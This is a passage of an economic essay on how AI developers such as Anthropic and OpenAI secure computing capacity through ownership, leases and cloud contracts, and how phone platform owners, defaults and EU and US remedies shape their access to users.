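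A developer can own some of its chips and rent the rest. If its customers need 60,000 chips around the clock and another 40,000 for eight hours a day, owning all 100,000 costs $7.2 million a day, renting them all costs $8.8 million, and owning the 60,000 while renting the rest costs $5.9 million. In practice, developers can run research experiments during many of the hours when customer demand is low, which favours owning more chips if the experiments are worth the cost of the computing time.

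### Ageing chips and changing rents

The example assumes that the chip stays useful for five years and that rents hold steady. Each row below changes one assumption. The rows with a shorter life count the whole investment as lost when the owner retires the chip, which slightly overstates the loss because the building will outlast the chip.

| Change to the example | Owning is cheaper above this utilisation |
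|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| The chip is worth running for only four years | 75% |
| The chip is worth running for only three years | 100% |
| Rents fall by 20% a year | 89% |
| Rents rise by 10% a year | 49% |
| The owner can let idle hours to others for $2 | 33% |

A chip can become obsolete while it still works. If power is scarce and a new accelerator does several times as much work per unit of power, the owner may do better to replace the old one. Rents for old chips usually fall at the same time, and a renter on a short contract can take advantage of that.

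In 2026 Nvidia was raising its prices, and short-term rental of computing capacity was expensive. A company that buys before such a rise keeps the old price, but so does one that rents on a long fixed-price contract. Rising prices are therefore more a reason to commit early, by buying or renting, than a reason to own.

### The value of waiting

A developer that postpones a decision can make it with better information. Economists call the gain from doing so an option value.

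Suppose a developer will know in a year whether a new product has succeeded, and success and failure are equally likely. A chip will be busy 60% of the time in the first year. Over the next four years, it will be busy all the time if the product succeeds and 20% of the time if it fails. Buying now costs $131,000 over five years in either case. Renting for the first year costs $26,000, after which the developer can buy four years of capacity for $105,000 if the product succeeds, or rent what it needs for $35,000 if it fails. Waiting costs $96,000 on average, so the option to wait is worth about $35,000 a chip.

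That calculation assumes that the developer can still buy chips a year later. If they have sold out and it has to keep renting at $5 an hour, success costs $175,000 over the four years. The average total rises to $131,000, and the developer gains nothing by waiting. If it can't rent either, it also loses the customers it could have served. A shortage can therefore eliminate the option value, which explains why developers with very uncertain forecasts still sign very large contracts.

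Anthropic's strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", according to Global Data Center Hub. This is sensible because a data centre takes a long time to build and can house any of the four families of chip that Anthropic uses, whereas accelerators become outdated quickly. However, some of the power and data centre agreements run for twenty years, with fuel costs passed on to Anthropic without a cap, while its chip leases from Broadcom run for five. If Anthropic no longer needed a site after its first five-year chip lease, it could still owe fifteen years of payments for the power.

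### Why renting is less flexible than it looks

The renter in the worked example pays only for hours used. Nobody offers hundreds of thousands of accelerators on those terms, since the owner would carry all the risk of idle machines, so large customers sign take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for a minimum amount even if they don't use it.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Its prospectus, published in October, put the minimum at $110.0 billion through April 2036 (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic owes this "regardless of actual usage" and must make up most shortfalls. It can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach. Similar agreements with Google and Microsoft brought the minimums to $276.2 billion in the amended prospectus,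 according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), although Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. While they last, these contracts are nearly as fixed a cost as buying the machines would be.

Anthropic's original agreement with SpaceX let either side end the $1.25-billion-a-month deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). The companies have since enlarged the deal, and by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on terms extending into 2029. The monthly cost will be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side can give notice to end the deal until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another.

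If Anthropic gave notice on both as early as it could, it would pay roughly $12–19 billion between December and its exit, depending on how the monthly fee is split between them. That is a small part of $120.5 billion, so the right to leave gives Anthropic real flexibility. But SpaceX has the same right. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX also told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, that it could easily find other customers because computing was so scarce. Anthropic usually arranges capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so if a supplier withdrew on 90 days' notice, Anthropic could be short of capacity for nine months or more.

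Short contracts also cost more. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, paying significantly more than it did for comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in one quarter, and Anthropic attributed its lower adjusted operating margin mainly to the short-term purchases.

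Moving work between suppliers also takes preparation. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that can assign jobs to Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from two manufacturers across several clouds. A developer without such software would find it hard to use a right to leave its supplier.

### Between a contract and ownership

Several arrangements fall between paying a cloud company's bill and owning a data centre. They differ most in who loses money if demand disappoints.

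A supplier can buy shares in its customer. Anthropic sold about $26.0 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC alongside its stock-market listing in November (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic's business shrinks, these companies lose on their shares and probably on their sales. Anthropic still owes its minimum payments, which come before anything shareholders receive.

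Some suppliers attach conditions to the money they provide. Google will supply up to $20 billion more, but it can defer funding tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic has usually beaten Google's targets, Zinner reports, and by the end of June it had drawn none of Google's money. Still, funding that depends on revenue is most likely to be withheld when a developer needs it most. Amazon's milestones encourage Anthropic to take on more capacity, which would be awkward if demand were falling.

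A developer can lease chips through a special-purpose company, which exists only to borrow money, buy the chips and lease them to the developer. The developer's rent repays the lenders. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes how the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged a deal of about $36 billion for Google's TPUs. The debt included about $31 billion of senior notes and $4.5 billion of junior debt, which absorbs losses first. Broadcom supported the senior notes with a promise about the chips' residual value, meaning what they will be worth later.

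If Anthropic needed fewer chips but could still pay, it would bear the loss until the lease ended. If it stopped paying, the special-purpose company would have to lease or sell used TPUs. If that raised only $20 billion against $35.5 billion of debt, the junior lenders would lose everything, and Broadcom would have to cover the remaining $11 billion of the shortfall as far as its promise extended. The senior lenders would bear any loss beyond that.

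Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. Under an agreement worth up to $42 billion, Anthropic can pay the rent on chips it leases from Broadcom with notes instead of cash, according to Rijo. The interest rate is 9%, or 13% for notes issued during a period of breach, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of deferred rent would become about $1.56 billion after five years. This gives a growing company time to earn the money but makes a wrong forecast more expensive.

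Companies can also build data centres through a joint venture. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX announced Stargate in January 2025 and planned to invest $500 billion over four years. SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations. "Stargate" has since become a label for many separate contracts. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and its investors built the data centre. Oracle leased it for about fifteen years and installed Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI rents the computing from Oracle. If OpenAI fails to pay, Oracle still owes rent on the buildings and has to find another use for the chips. The owners of the buildings and their lenders lose money only if Oracle defaults too.

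| Arrangement | Who loses if demand falls but the developer can pay | Who loses if the developer cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer buys the machines | Developer | Its shareholders, then its lenders |
| Cloud contract with a minimum | Developer, up to the minimum | Cloud company |
| Rental on 90 days' notice | Developer for 90 days, then the owner | Owner |
| Lease through a special-purpose company | Developer, until the lease ends | Junior lenders, then the guarantor and senior lenders |
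| Stargate's Abilene site | OpenAI, under its contract with Oracle | Oracle, then the buildings' owners and lenders |
| Supplier's equity stake | All shareholders, including the supplier | All shareholders, including the supplier |

A developer can keep hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment off its balance sheet and still bear most of the risk that demand will fall short. Its landlords and lenders mainly take on the risk that the developer will go bankrupt.

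### Division of labour or control

These ties worried American competition officials before they reached their present size. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Using internal documents that the FTC had legally compelled the companies to provide, the staff found that the cloud companies had acquired equity in the developers and rights to a share of their revenue. In some cases they also gained consultation rights, some control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud, so part of the money returned to the investor as sales.

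The study did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but it warned that such partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing and engineers, make it harder for a developer to switch clouds, and give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that others could not get.

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, takes a much more favourable view in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). He argues that the partnerships are mostly an efficient division of labour, in which platforms such as Microsoft specialise in capital and computing infrastructure while developers specialise in invention. In his view, the partnerships let developers enter a market that would otherwise be too expensive for them. Developers usually work with several platforms, so no single platform can easily shut them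 out. Barnett adds that companies with apparently secure leads in digital markets have often lost them, as Nokia and BlackBerry did in mobile phones.

Later events support Barnett on exclusivity. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's only cloud provider in 2025, and Anthropic now buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. But having several suppliers doesn't reduce the total Anthropic has promised to spend. If it moves a new project from Amazon to Google, it still owes the minimum it promised each company.

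Anthropic shares some of the FTC staff's concerns. It warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete, Forlini reports. Buying from several rivals can therefore expose a developer's plans to all of them. The warning isn't evidence that a supplier has misused information, because companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus.

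Barnett and the FTC staff disagree partly about whose interests matter. Barnett asks whether the partnerships harm competition, and a market with several strong clouds and several strong developers can stay competitive even if one developer has signed a bad contract. But a developer deciding what to own has to worry about signing that contract, so the FTC staff's account of switching costs is more useful to it, though Barnett's argument explains why independence would be expensive.

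### The cost of capital

A company's cost of capital is the rate of return that its investors and lenders require. Google can pay for data centres out of its search profits, and it can borrow cheaply because lenders trust those profits. Investors in a young developer require a higher return because of the risk that it will fail.

The $3 an hour in the utilisation example left out this return. Suppose each company pays the full $131,000 for a chip upfront and recovers it in equal annual amounts over five years. Owning the chip costs $3.46 an hour at a 5% cost of capital and $4.47 at 15%. A developer with the 15% rate needs 89% utilisation for owning to be cheaper than renting at $5 an hour. A cloud company with the 5% rate could charge that developer $4 an hour, make a profit and still be cheaper than ownership. This is the division of labour that Barnett describes.

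The risk remains when a richer company buys the machines. If Google builds a data centre for one young customer, its shareholders bear the risk that the customer will fail, so 5% may be too low a rate for that project. A cloud company can protect itself by demanding a long minimum commitment, which shifts much of the risk back to the developer.

Even Google is looking beyond its profits to fund its AI building programme. By June 2026 it had announced plans to raise $80 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Google can choose when to raise money, but a developer that depends on investors may have to accept whatever price they offer.

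Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record, and according to 24/7 Wall St. an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Anthropic still sold its shares at $83 on 18 November, raising about $91.6 billion before fees, in addition to the $26.0 billion from its suppliers. At a price 20% lower, it would have had to sell about 1.38 billion shares instead of 1.10 billion to raise the same sum, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

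A bad market did not stop Anthropic, the strongest developer, from raising money. It had already reported revenue of almost $17 billion for the third quarter, and in October it had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But a developer that rents still depends on lenders, because its suppliers borrow from them, and Anthropic's smaller suppliers may find it harder to raise money. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in total commitments, about $213.8 billion can be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier's success in finding finance. For instance, $34.9 billion of its commitment to Lambda, a specialist cloud company, lapses if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its facility. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies that relied on AI data centres for their revenue. He had an interest in the claim because SpaceX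 competes with those companies, but Anthropic has also warned its investors that expensive finance could delay or reduce the capacity it has ordered.

### Two firms that earn half of what they expected

Suppose two firms each expect $100 billion a year in revenue from AI, commit to spending $60 billion a year on computing for five years, and have other costs of $20 billion a year. Each expects a profit of $20 billion a year. If revenue comes in at $50 billion a year for both, each loses $30 billion a year.

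The firm whose search business earns $100 billion a year now earns $70 billion in total. Its shareholders are unhappy, but it can keep the machines running until demand catches up, or use them for its other services. The other firm has no other business and $60 billion in the bank, which will run out after two years. To last all five, it has to raise another $90 billion from investors who have just seen it miss its forecast by half. If it can't, the first firm may buy its accelerators at a discount.

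The second firm could have protected itself by renting half of its computing capacity on short-notice contracts. If that half cost 25% more, its computing bill would have been $67.5 billion a year.

| Profit per year | Revenue as forecast | Half the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All computing on five-year commitments | $20 billion | −$30 billion |
| Half on short notice, at 25% more | $12.5 billion | $0 |

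The flexible plan costs $7.5 billion a year more than the long commitment if the forecast is right, and $30 billion a year less if the forecast is badly wrong. It has the higher average profit if the chance of the bad outcome is above 20%. A much smaller chance is enough to justify it for a firm that the long commitment could bankrupt. A rich firm can accept worse odds on a long commitment, which is an advantage in a race to build capacity.

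Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that Anthropic's customers can leave more easily than Anthropic can get out of its computing commitments. If its third-quarter revenue had been half as large, the $9.9 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure would have exceeded it. But its forecasts have mostly been too low. Anthropic has admitted underestimating how much computing it would need, which led it to buy expensive short-term capacity that quarter. It spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025 but only 55% a year later, because revenue had outgrown the capacity it had ordered in advance. A more cautious developer that ordered less capacity would have avoided the high ratio of 2025 but had much less to sell in 2026.

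### Spare capacity and the case of SpaceX

A company that has built too much computing capacity can rent out the excess. Once the machines exist, any rent above the running cost is better than leaving them idle, even if it doesn't cover what they cost to build. The company could also move downstream and use the spare hours for an application of its own, but it would then give up any rent it could have charged for them. If an application earns $4 an hour from a chip that a competitor would rent for $5, the company makes more by renting out the chip.

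SpaceX uses its own computing capacity and also rents it out. Its AI business, xAI, built the Colossus data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, to train and run Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, while SpaceX moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. SpaceX told investors that the deal was a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity" and that it expected to sign more like it, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor gives it a popular coding tool that can run on its own models and machines.

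So far SpaceX has done best by renting out its computing capacity. In the third quarter of 2026 a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided about $5.0 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue. SpaceX made its first profit as a public company that quarter, and *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) credits its AI business. The capacity supports Claude, a competitor of Grok, but SpaceX evidently values the rent more than what it could have earned by using the capacity for Grok. The 90-day clause lets SpaceX take the capacity back if that changes.

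This is good evidence that owning data centres pays during a shortage. But selling spare capacity is poor insurance against a general fall in demand, because other owners would have idle machines to rent out at the same time. In the utilisation example, an owner who can rent out idle hours at $2 each needs to use the chip for its own work only a third of the time. If a glut pushes the rent down to 50 cents, that share rises to 56%, nearly what it was with no outside customers.

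## Access to users: operating systems, defaults and being shut out

A developer with a strong model and enough chips still has to reach users. Many of them will use its product on a phone that runs Apple's iOS or Google's Android, and both companies offer their own assistants. Each could gain from foreclosure, which here means cutting competitors off from users rather than from chips. Either company can partly foreclose a rival assistant without banning it, for example by letting it run on the phone but making it slower to open and denying it access to the user's calendar.

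### The power of a default

A default is what people get if they do nothing. Search engines offer the best evidence of what defaults are worth, because Google has paid for them for many years. Fiona Scott Morton reports that Google gave Apple about 36% of search revenue, more than $20 billion a year, to be the default search engine on Apple's devices (Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*).

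In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues used an experiment with American desktop users to investigate why defaults work. When they made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's market share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When they changed the default from Google to Bing, many users never changed it back. They also paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third of them preferred to keep using it. People apparently give the setting little attention, but using a product can improve their opinion of it. A default therefore gives a product to users who would never have tried it, and some of them come to like it.

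### What the owner of an operating system decides

Suppose a driver asks a phone to move Thursday's dentist appointment and update the calendar. The assistant has to hear its name while the screen is off, find the dentist's last message, reply in the messaging app, wait perhaps an hour for an answer, and then change the calendar entry. The operating system's owner decides whether an assistant may take each of these steps.

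| The owner decides | What a chat app needs | What an agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers the wake word and button | An icon to tap | An immediate start, even with the screen off |
| Who can read the screen and app data | Text that the user types or pastes | The message or booking the user is talking about |
| Who can act inside other apps | Nothing | Permission to send, book and change things |
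| Who can run in the background | A few seconds to finish a reply | Minutes or hours of work |
| Who can use the phone's own AI models and chips | Little, since a data centre can reply | Quick, private processing of sound and images |
| What the app store charges | A share of subscription income | The same share, from a smaller margin |

Android shows how an operating system's owner can reserve these abilities for its own assistant. A phone uses a small, low-power processor to detect its wake word, and Scott Morton found that Google had blocked other companies from using it this way. Holding down the home button opened Google's own tools, which could read what was on the screen. Only one assistant at a time could search the central store of data that apps keep on the phone.

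Google also reserved for Gemini two ways of acting in other apps. One is a set of commands, such as "send a message", that an app's developer makes available to assistants. The other, Computer Control, lets the assistant open an app in a separate virtual window and tap through it as a person would. A user could still install ChatGPT or Claude on the same phone and talk to it at length. But one missing permission can make the others of little use. In the dentist example, an agent that can read the message but can't reply to it is little help to the driver.

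Store fees also take a larger share of the margin on agents than on chat. Apple's standard commission on subscriptions bought in iPhone apps is 30% in the first year and 15% afterwards, although courts and regulators have forced exceptions in some countries. Apple pays no commission on its own assistant. On a $20 monthly subscription, another developer keeps $14 in the first year. If a chat customer costs $4 a month to serve, the commission cuts the margin from $16 to $10. An agent that works for hours uses much more computing, and if it costs $12 a month, the margin falls from $8 to $2.

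### The defensive argument and the Chicago objection

The defensive argument for owning a device or an operating system has three premises:

1. The owner of the operating system can shut a model developer out, or make its product worse.
2. The owner has a reason to do so.
3. No other route to users is good enough.

If all three hold, a developer that relies on Apple and Google could lose its customers to a worse assistant. Having its own device, as OpenAI plans to, would reduce that risk.

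The owner's reason for excluding rivals is not obvious. Lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago, among them Robert Bork, argued that a monopolist can collect its monopoly profit only once, so it gains nothing by shutting out a better product. Suppose a phone with no assistant is worth $800 to a buyer, the owner's assistant adds $80 and an outside one adds $100. If the owner excludes the outside assistant, it can charge $880. If it lets the assistant in, it can charge up to $900, or charge $880 and collect the other $20 from the assistant's developer, so exclusion costs the owner $20 a phone.

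Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole replied in *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2007) that a monopolist may be unable to collect even its one monopoly profit without shutting somebody out. In the earlier double-marginalisation example, the price was 100 − Q, each unit cost 20, and the largest possible profit was 1,600, from selling 40 units at 60. Suppose the phone's owner tries to collect that profit by selling developers A and B the right to supply 20 units each, for 800 apiece.

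But once A has paid 800 for its right, the owner can earn more by letting B supply 30 units, which lowers the price to 50. B then earns 900, which the owner can collect, while A earns only 600. A foresees this and won't pay 800. If neither developer can see the other's contract, each supplies about 26.7 units, and the owner can collect only 1,422 in total. The owner can get back to 1,600 by buying A and refusing to deal with B.

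An exclusive contract with A would have the same effect, so this reply explains why the owner of a phone platform might shut out rivals, but not why it would need to own a model. The reply also depends on contracts being secret and on the owner being unable to bind itself. A public, lasting commitment to equal terms would remove the problem.

Phones depart from the Chicago argument in other ways too. The owner makes the $20 gain only if it can charge for access. If it must give access free of charge, favouring its own assistant is one of the few ways left to profit from its position. A successful outside assistant might also weaken the phone business, because a person can change phones more easily if an agent carries out most of their tasks and works equally well on any handset. In a similar case, an American court found in 1999 that Microsoft had obstructed the Netscape browser because programs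 that ran in a browser could have made Windows less important.

### Apple and Siri

Apple's treatment of outside models fits parts of both theories. From December 2024, Siri could pass a question to ChatGPT. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini. Apple reportedly pays about $1 billion a year for a version with around a trillion parameters, but Scott Morton points out that this price is hard to interpret because Google pays Apple far more for search. Google could raise its search payment and, in effect, pay Apple to use Gemini.

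Apple introduced Siri AI in June 2026 as part of iOS 27. Its app opens with Siri, and users can switch to ChatGPT (Mendes (2026), *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Apple did not announce the wider choice of chatbots that people had expected (Pritchard (2026), *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*). In September, AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reported code in test versions of iOS 27 that would let users replace Siri AI with another assistant. The code suggests what Apple could offer, but companies often leave such features unreleased.

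OpenAI kept its place on the iPhone, but it became an alternative inside an app whose default runs on a competitor's model. After a month with the new Siri, Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, called its chatbot abilities a serious threat to OpenAI. Apple, however, licensed a stronger model from outside even though it has its own, as the Chicago argument predicts. Its choice has excluded Google's rivals more than Apple's. Elon Musk's xAI made a similar complaint in August 2025, when ChatGPT was Siri's only outside chatbot, in a lawsuit alleging that Apple's arrangement with OpenAI shut out competitors such as Grok. The suit named both companies.

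In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act, which applies to the largest platforms, also requires Apple to give competitors the same access to iOS features as its own services get. Scott Morton argues that licensing Gemini doesn't release Apple from this duty, because Apple still decides how the parts fit together. In June 2026 Apple said it would delay Siri AI in the EU and blamed the Act. Owning the phone has given Apple control over rival assistants, but Apple is also keeping its own best assistant out of a large market, at least for a time.

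### Gemini on Android

About 60% of European mobile users have Android devices. On 16 July 2026 the EU ordered Google to open 11 Android features to other AI services. The features listed in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* closely match what an agent needs. They include the home button, the wake word, data stored by apps, the live camera and microphone feed, and the ability to act in other apps and run in the background. Google has to provide access free of charge, on other manufacturers' phones as well as its own, and an assistant doesn't have to be the default to qualify. Competitors must get new functions of these features as soon as Google's own services can use them.

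Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027, but Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. The draft of April 2026 would have opened most features by January 2027. For five sensitive features, including acting in apps, Google may require outside companies to meet privacy and security standards, and both Google and independent bodies will certify companies. A legal commentary published by Wolters Kluwer concluded that the final decision gave Google back some of the control the draft would have taken away.

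Google objected that outside apps with deep permissions would bypass the phone's safety protections (Siddiqui 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). An agent that reads messages and operates a banking app could indeed obey instructions that a criminal has hidden in a message. But Gemini is open to the same attack, so this risk is a better argument for testing every assistant than for allowing only one.

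By late September, Google had appealed to the EU's General Court (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). It argues that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, 2026, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*). An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order. If the order survives, Europeans will be able to choose ChatGPT or another assistant as their preferred one and call it by voice (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*).

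The order leaves defaults almost untouched. Phone makers may still choose which assistant to preinstall and accept payment for it, so a developer can pay for a place on phones without making them. Samsung made such a deal in February 2026, when it announced that the search company Perplexity's assistant would have its own wake phrase on new Galaxy phones. But Google could outbid most of its competitors for such deals.

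### The American search remedies

American courts have approached the problem through Google's contracts. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying for exclusive defaults. By the time he ruled on remedies in September 2025, chatbots had become an important part of the case. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android, but he barred it from exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google also can't require phone makers to take Gemini in order to get its app store or payments, and it has to share some search data with qualified competitors.

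Google can still pay for default placement, as long as the deal isn't exclusive. In December 2025 Judge Amit Mehta limited default contracts for search and AI apps to one year, so a developer with a better offer can compete for the placement every year. Both sides have appealed.

The American ruling helps a developer that wants a phone maker to preinstall its app, but it doesn't cover the permissions the app will have once installed, so a chat app gains more from it than an agent does. The European Commission deals with both permissions and data. Google must start sharing anonymised search data in January 2027, and chatbots that offer search can apply for it, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

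### Reaching people without an operating system

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, without having a phone or an operating system of its own. That is the strongest evidence against the claim that a developer needs one. Microsoft owns Windows, put its Copilot assistant on the taskbar and had PC makers add a Copilot key to keyboards from 2024. Yet in October 2025 it reported about 150 million monthly users across all its Copilot apps, while ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. Being the default wasn't enough to make people prefer Copilot when they had already chosen another assistant.

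But people came to ChatGPT mainly to chat, and a chat app needs almost nothing from the operating system. While it was growing, neither Siri nor Google's older assistant could hold a comparable conversation. Its success shows that a much better product can overcome a default, but not whether an agent could do the same against a built-in assistant of similar quality with more permissions.

The risk of being shut out also depends on the device. On a desktop computer, a program can usually read files, run other programs and stay open all day once the user agrees. Coding agents run there or on servers. A developer that earns most of its money from programmers and businesses therefore has much less to fear from Apple and Google than one that wants to manage people's daily lives.

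A browser is a partial substitute for an operating system. An assistant inside a browser can read the open page, and it can click and type on sites where the user has already logged in, without permission from the computer's owner for each site. A browser is also far cheaper to make than an operating system, because the developer can start from existing code. OpenAI released a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for Mac computers in October 2025. It is built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, so OpenAI relies on a competitor for much of the underlying engineering.

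On phones, a browser can't operate other apps, and in most countries Apple requires browsers to use its own engine. Website owners can resist too. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity to stop the agent in Perplexity's browser from shopping on Amazon's site. A developer that builds a browser to avoid depending on the operating system's owner may therefore have to negotiate with the owners of the most popular websites.

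OpenAI has also brought other companies' services into ChatGPT through apps that run inside a conversation, introduced in October 2025 with early partners such as Booking.com, Canva and Spotify. OpenAI's servers contact the partner's servers directly, so the phone's operating system isn't involved. In the dentist example, ChatGPT could change an online calendar this way once the user had connected the account, but it still couldn't read a text message that exists only on the phone. If the calendar is Google's, the agent still needs a competitor's cooperation, but for access to the calendar instead of the operating system.

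Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outside companies and users adapt to particular purposes, were a precursor to these apps. People had made more than a hundred thousand of them by the time *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) suggested that they might be the first step in turning ChatGPT into a platform. A platform gives OpenAI some of the benefits of an operating system, since companies come to OpenAI for access to its users, but it doesn't provide a wake button.

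### What ownership does to the choice of model

A developer that defends itself by buying the product that brings it customers no longer has to fear that the product's owner will switch to another model, but the product also loses the option of switching. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off with an economic model. A developer charges an application company a fee for each unit of use, and the application company puts effort into adapting the AI model for its customers. After one period, a rival developer offers an equally capable AI model. By then the application company knows the original AI model well, so it takes less effort to keep adapting it. But anything the original developer has published, such as its tools or its AI model's design, also makes the rival's AI model easier to adapt.

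Let θ be the revenue from each unit of use, w the fee, c a number that sets the cost of adaptation, and η the openness of the AI model. In the first period, an effort of Q costs cQ²/(1 + η). The application company chooses the effort that gives it the most profit, which is

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c

Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with θ = 5, c = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. If experience has no effect on costs, the original developer does best to charge the high fee, publish everything and let the application company leave after one period. The application company's effort in the first period is 2.5 × 2.5 / 2, or about 3.1. In the second period, it moves to the rival, which charges only 0.5, and benefits from the openness of both developers, so its effort rises to 2.5 × 2.5 × 4.5 / 2, or about 14.1.

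If the original developer owns the application company, it charges that company no fee, which gives the same saving as ending double marginalisation. First-period effort doubles to 2.5 × 5 / 2, or 6.25. But the product has to keep using the owner's AI model, so second-period effort is also 6.25, less than half of what the independent company would have put in.

The result changes when there is learning, meaning that earlier use of an AI model reduces the cost of adapting it. If k measures how much each unit of earlier use reduces that cost, the integrated firm's second-period effort is 6.25 × (1 + 6.25k). The table follows from Xu and colleagues' formulas and illustrative values. Joint profit covers the developer and the application company but not the rival.

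| Arrangement | First-period effort | Second-period effort | Joint profit | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.4 | 103.8 |
| Integrated, no learning (k = 0) | 6.25 | 6.25 | 31.3 | 39.1 |
| Integrated, k = 0.15 | 6.25 | 12.1 | 45.9 | 92.9 |
| Integrated, k = 0.19 | 6.25 | 13.7 | 49.8 | 113.0 |

The row for separate firms is the same for all these values of k, because the application company leaves for the rival in each case. Xu and colleagues prove that profit, users' benefit and total welfare each have a threshold value of k, above which integration raises them and below which it lowers them. In this example, integration raises the two firms' combined profit once k passes about 0.12, when a period's experience reduces the cost of adaptation by about 44%. Users gain only once k passes about 0.17, where the reduction is about 52%, so between those values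 integration raises profit but leaves users worse off.

The thresholds depend on strong assumptions. The two AI models are equally capable, each developer chooses from a fixed set of fees, and the application company considers only its current profit, so it never puts in extra effort to gain experience. Most importantly, the integrated firm can't use the rival's AI model at all. Xu and colleagues also consider a firm that can use the rival's model for part of its work. It does so when that earns more, and users are better off than if it used only its own model.

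Assuming equal capability probably understates the loss from a tie. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data to April 2026, reports that the number of developers offering the best performance for a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a model typically stayed among the best for only a few months. A product that can use only its owner's AI model will therefore often run on one that isn't the best available. An owner whose model leads for years would lose much less.

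Cursor, now part of SpaceX, built its coding tool on models from several developers, and Xu and colleagues use it as an example of an independent application company. If SpaceX restricted Cursor to Grok, it would be making the bet described in the table, and with a weaker model. Apple has avoided tying its phone to its own model by renting one from another company. A model developer that makes its own device will find it harder to use a competitor's model, because the purpose of the device is to bring users to the developer's own.

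### How the risk of legal action limits integration

Foreclosure can also be illegal, and more powerful companies are more likely to face legal action over it. Korinek and Vipra warn that a large technology company that combines with a model developer could cut off its rivals' inputs or their routes to customers, and that fewer independent firms could mean less innovation. They also accept that integration can lower prices and prevent hold-up, so they favour rules on conduct, such as a duty to serve similar customers on similar terms, along with stronger powers to stop harmful acquisitions before they happen. The OECD lists exclusive partnerships and default settings among the main ways AI applications could be foreclosed. It also notes that integrated firms can favour their own products and bundle AI with existing ones even while model prices fall. Its price index for language models fell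 by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

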